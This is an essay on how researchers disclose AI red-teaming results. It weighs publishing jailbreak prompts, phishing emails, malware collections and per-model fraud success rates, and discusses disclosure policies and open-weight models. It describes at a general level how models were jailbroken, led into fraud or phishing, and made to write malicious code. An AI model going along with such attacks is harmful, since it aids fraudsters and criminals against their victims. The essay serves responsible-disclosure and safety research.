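Success rates that rank models by safety also show criminals which models would be most useful to them. In Squire's marketplace tests, Kimi K3 was the only one of ten models to get payment from all four kinds of buyer at least 60% of the time. With four other models, each payment cost less than half a cent in computing. A fraudster could use these figures to choose a model, but a consumer group could also use them to press the developers. Publishing them seems right, because a fraudster can find a willing model by trying a few, while most readers would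 never run such a test.

Publishing an exact prompt saves an attacker roughly what it would cost to find one. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak costs $58 for Grok 4.5 and at least $14,200 for Claude Fable 5, so publishing one would save an attacker very little in Grok's case and a good deal in Fable's. The better a model's defences, the stronger the reason to withhold the prompt, but other researchers also most want to check claims to have broken well-defended models.

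Malicious code written by a model can stay dangerous for longer than the prompt that produced it. A new classifier may block the prompt, but it doesn't stop ransomware the model has already written. This is less of a concern for most fraud text, since many people already have similar messages in their spam folders.

Even partial details can help attackers. In October 2026 the security firm Calif, which had helped report flaws in the programming language PHP, mistakenly published a video of its attack working. The video revealed only a little about the flaws, but copies spread on social media after it was deleted and helped other people develop working attacks sooner, according to an account on Simon Willison's weblog. A screenshot of a jailbroken chat could do similar damage if it shows part of the prompt.

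### What recent papers held back

Researchers who study AI and fraud differ widely in what they release. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), listed in the table, examines how an organisation's instructions to an AI email agent can leave the agent open to phishing.

| Study | Released | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Squire | All prompts, code, labels and transcripts | Nothing mentioned |
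| Ji and colleagues | Simplified prompts and the code for querying models | Full prompts and generated pages, after a temporary release |
| Francia and colleagues | Analysis code, anonymised ratings, survey materials and the prompt that generated the emails | The emails themselves and participants' details |
| *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* | A set of phishing emails, with ways to detect them | Prompt templates for generating phishing |

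Squire makes a convincing case for full release. She argues that consumer agencies and security companies already describe the delivery-fee scam publicly, and that the seller's instructions plainly describe the same scam. Her main finding is that such a description was enough, and nobody could check this without seeing the instructions. Full release mainly risks weakening the test itself, because future models may see the scenario in their training data and recognise the test instead of the scam. Squire recommends keeping private variants for later rounds.

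Ji and colleagues made the full prompts and fake login pages available only for artifact evaluation, in which reviewers check that a paper's code and data work as described. They promise to remove both from public access afterwards. Someone could copy the files before then, so a private link for the reviewers would have been safer. Ji and colleagues warn that a model's output can be sensitive to small changes in a prompt, so the simplified prompts that remain may give different results. Other researchers will be able to repeat the general procedure but may not be able to reproduce the reported success rates.

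Francia and colleagues withheld the emails to protect participants' privacy. They had less reason to worry about attackers, and they printed the generation prompt in full. Because of their choice to withhold the emails, outsiders cannot repeat the analyses that depend on the original text or on participants' backgrounds.

#### Notice to developers

Squire, Ji and colleagues, and *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* all include ethics statements, but none of the statements mentions telling a developer before publication or waiting for a fix. This omission matters least for the email agents, because their weakness was in instructions that any organisation might write. There was no single company to warn, so publication was the practical way to reach the people who could fix the problem.

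Ji and colleagues had more reason to notify developers before publishing. They used known methods of getting around safeguards on models from identifiable companies, including OpenAI and Google, and expected developers to benefit from their analysis after publication. They may have contacted the companies without mentioning it. If they didn't contact them, sending an email a few weeks before publication would have taken almost no effort.

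#### The argument that attackers already have it

Many researchers justify publication by saying that their work adds little to what attackers can already do. *AgentPhishing* (2026), a study of phishing emails that get past AI email agents, makes this argument in its ethics statement. It says that anyone who can repeatedly generate emails and score them against commercial models already has the basic capability, while defenders learn which behaviours lead agents to fail.

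This is a good reason to report that the method works and what kinds of failure it reveals, but a weaker reason to publish the most successful emails, which an attacker would otherwise have to spend time and money finding. The emails in the study use fictional people and organisations, and their links don't work, so an attacker would have to adapt them. That is presumably still easier than starting from scratch.

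*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) makes a similar argument for publishing prompts that ask models to find security flaws. The researchers tested models on known flaws in old versions of plugins for WordPress, a widely used system for building websites. They plan to publish all their prompts, code and data because the prompts are simple and defenders can use them too.

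The prompts probably add little. The models' other findings are a bigger concern, because the models reported more flaws than the researchers could thoroughly review. The researchers assumed that many of these were imaginary or already fixed, and write that they would otherwise have reported the valid ones to the plugins' developers. But a few could still be real and unfixed. It would be safer to leave unchecked findings out of the public data until somebody has tested them on the plugins' current versions.

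### Access to collections of test requests

Young and Moody reviewed thirteen malicious-code collections and report that none restricted access at first release and none has a documented policy for removing dangerous material on request. Several of the collections contain malicious code or jailbreak text with reported success rates above 60%. Five of the collections state no licence on the pages Young and Moody checked, so it is unclear what other researchers may legally do with them.

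The review's count of thirteen collections without access restrictions conflicts with its description of one of them, MOCHA. Young and Moody write that MOCHA's test sets are "gated" on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, and that its 10,084 training prompts are available only on request. By that description, only twelve collections are unrestricted, though MOCHA's creators may have added the restrictions later. The finding about takedown policies does not have this problem, although some collections have public pages where a user could raise a complaint.

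MOCHA also shows what defenders lose when researchers restrict access. Training models on the 10,084 prompts raised their refusal rates by up to 36% on similar requests and up to 32.4% on other tests, without reducing their ability to write ordinary code. Developers of small models, who might benefit most from this material, now have to ask for it.

Young and Moody chose a middle course for their own collections. They plan to publish the first collection's labels and software openly, but to give the text of the prompts only to "bona fide researchers" who ask for it for defensive work. They also restrict access to the larger second collection and added a licence condition against using its data to train systems that generate malware.

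These restrictions can't do much to limit access to material that is already public. Most of the prompts come from collections that anyone can download, and Young and Moody note that researchers could rebuild one part, the 388 requests for harmful information, from the original source and the published labels. The licence condition applies to Young and Moody's own additions, while each prompt keeps its original licence, and a criminal would probably ignore both.

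Restricted access makes more sense for prompts that have never been public. It prevents casual copying, gives the maintainers a record of who has the data, and helps keep the prompts out of future training sets. But the maintainers have to decide who counts as a genuine researcher, and requiring a university address would exclude many of the people who find jailbreaks. Young and Moody's advice to name a maintainer and a contact for removal requests is easier to follow and would also suit open collections.

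### Openness and secrecy

The best argument for full openness is that readers otherwise have to trust the researcher. A success rate depends on the prompts, the number of attempts and the judge, so if a paper withholds the prompts and outputs, readers have to accept all of these choices without checking them. Open publication also reaches small developers and security teams that would never receive a private report, and it lets others see when a developer is slow to act.

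The case for withholding a jailbreak rests largely on timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that attackers could use a published jailbreak to collect dangerous information before the developer blocks it. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, so the danger is not purely theoretical. Publication is also irreversible, so withholding a prompt at first keeps both options open.

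That asymmetry is a much stronger reason to delay publication than to forbid it permanently. If researchers can never mention a jailbreak, the public and policymakers can't tell how often safeguards fail or how quickly companies respond. The details may also come out anyway. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities, and treat the case as a warning to companies that make excessive legal threats or break their promises to researchers.

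The first-hand account of the jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to SpaceXAI is a useful model of partial disclosure. It describes how the company responded without showing attackers how to reproduce the result. Readers have to trust its authors' claims, which is easier when one of them runs an established testing organisation.

#### Researchers without an institution

Independent jailbreakers can't rely on that kind of trust. In June 2026, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards shortly after its launch and obtained harmful material about hacking and chemistry. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, he later published what he described as the model's internal instructions. Anthropic did not confirm that the text was genuine, and replied that his examples did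 not prove a real jailbreak.

Such a dispute is hard to judge from outside. The examples may have contained nothing that Anthropic meant to block, or Anthropic may have set the standard for a "real" jailbreak too high. Fable 5 also passes some blocked requests to a weaker model, so a posted answer might not have come from Fable 5.

A claim is even harder to check when the researcher announces a universal jailbreak but keeps the method secret. Publishing the prompt might settle the question, but it would also give everyone the jailbreak. It is better for an independent laboratory to reproduce the jailbreak privately and confirm the result, including the model version and the number of attempts. The researcher could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the prompt that doesn't reveal its text. If the prompt later became public, anyone could check it against the hash.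 A match would prove that the researcher had the prompt when the hash was published, but not that the prompt worked.

### Transluce's exceptions

Part IV of Transluce's disclosure policy lists five exceptions to its usual practice. The most important, for hazardous information, allows Transluce to withhold details whose release would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as those that would help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The exception also covers other content that would mainly benefit malicious actors. Transluce may give the developer more detail than it gives the public.

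Working ransomware would clearly qualify for withholding. A scam script is a harder case, because banks could use it to train staff and customers. Transluce would have to judge whether fraudsters would learn anything new from it.

The second exception lets Transluce withhold some prompts to verify a fix. Suppose a tester has 100 prompts that work, gives the developer 60 and keeps 40. If none of the 60 works after the fix but 30 of the 40 withheld prompts still do, the developer has mostly blocked the examples and left the weakness in place. The tester should choose the 40 at random, since a hand-picked group might be harder to block. Withholding prompts gives the developer fewer examples to learn from, so Transluce commits to trying to supply representative and reproducible ones.

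Under the third exception, uncooperative developers may get no advance notice. This gives companies a reason to treat researchers well, but it also puts their customers at risk, because customers learn of a flaw no earlier than attackers do. The exception for hazardous information still applies in these cases, so Transluce could announce that a product has a serious flaw without explaining how to exploit it. That would put pressure on the company at much less risk to its customers.

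The other two exceptions cover binding agreements and sensitive personal information. The privacy exception is particularly relevant to tests of targeted phishing, in which a model may compile a profile of a real person.

### Models that nobody can recall

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. If a tester finds a jailbreak for Claude, Anthropic can try to block it for every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model can repair the next version, but can't change the copies people already have. Mishra and colleagues note that models running offline also don't receive policy updates and aren't subject to limits on the number of requests.

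An embargo does much less good for open-weight models, because many copies will still be vulnerable when it ends. That could be a reason to publish immediately, or to keep the exact prompt secret forever. Transluce leans towards secrecy. Its exception for hazardous information applies especially to open-weight models and other systems where a fix is not feasible.

Keeping a jailbreak prompt for an open-weight model secret may achieve less than it seems to, because criminals can often download an uncensored version of the model and don't need a jailbreak. A better reason to withhold the prompt is that it might also work on closed models, whose developers can still block it.

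Many customers also use open-weight models through hosting companies, as Squire did in her tests, and those companies can add their own filters. Transluce's policy allows it to warn hosts as well as developers about security vulnerabilities. A tester could publish the success rate and the general class of technique immediately, but keep the prompt private until the hosts and the developers of similar closed models have had time to respond. Any working malware the model produced should stay private even after that, because it can do harm without the model.
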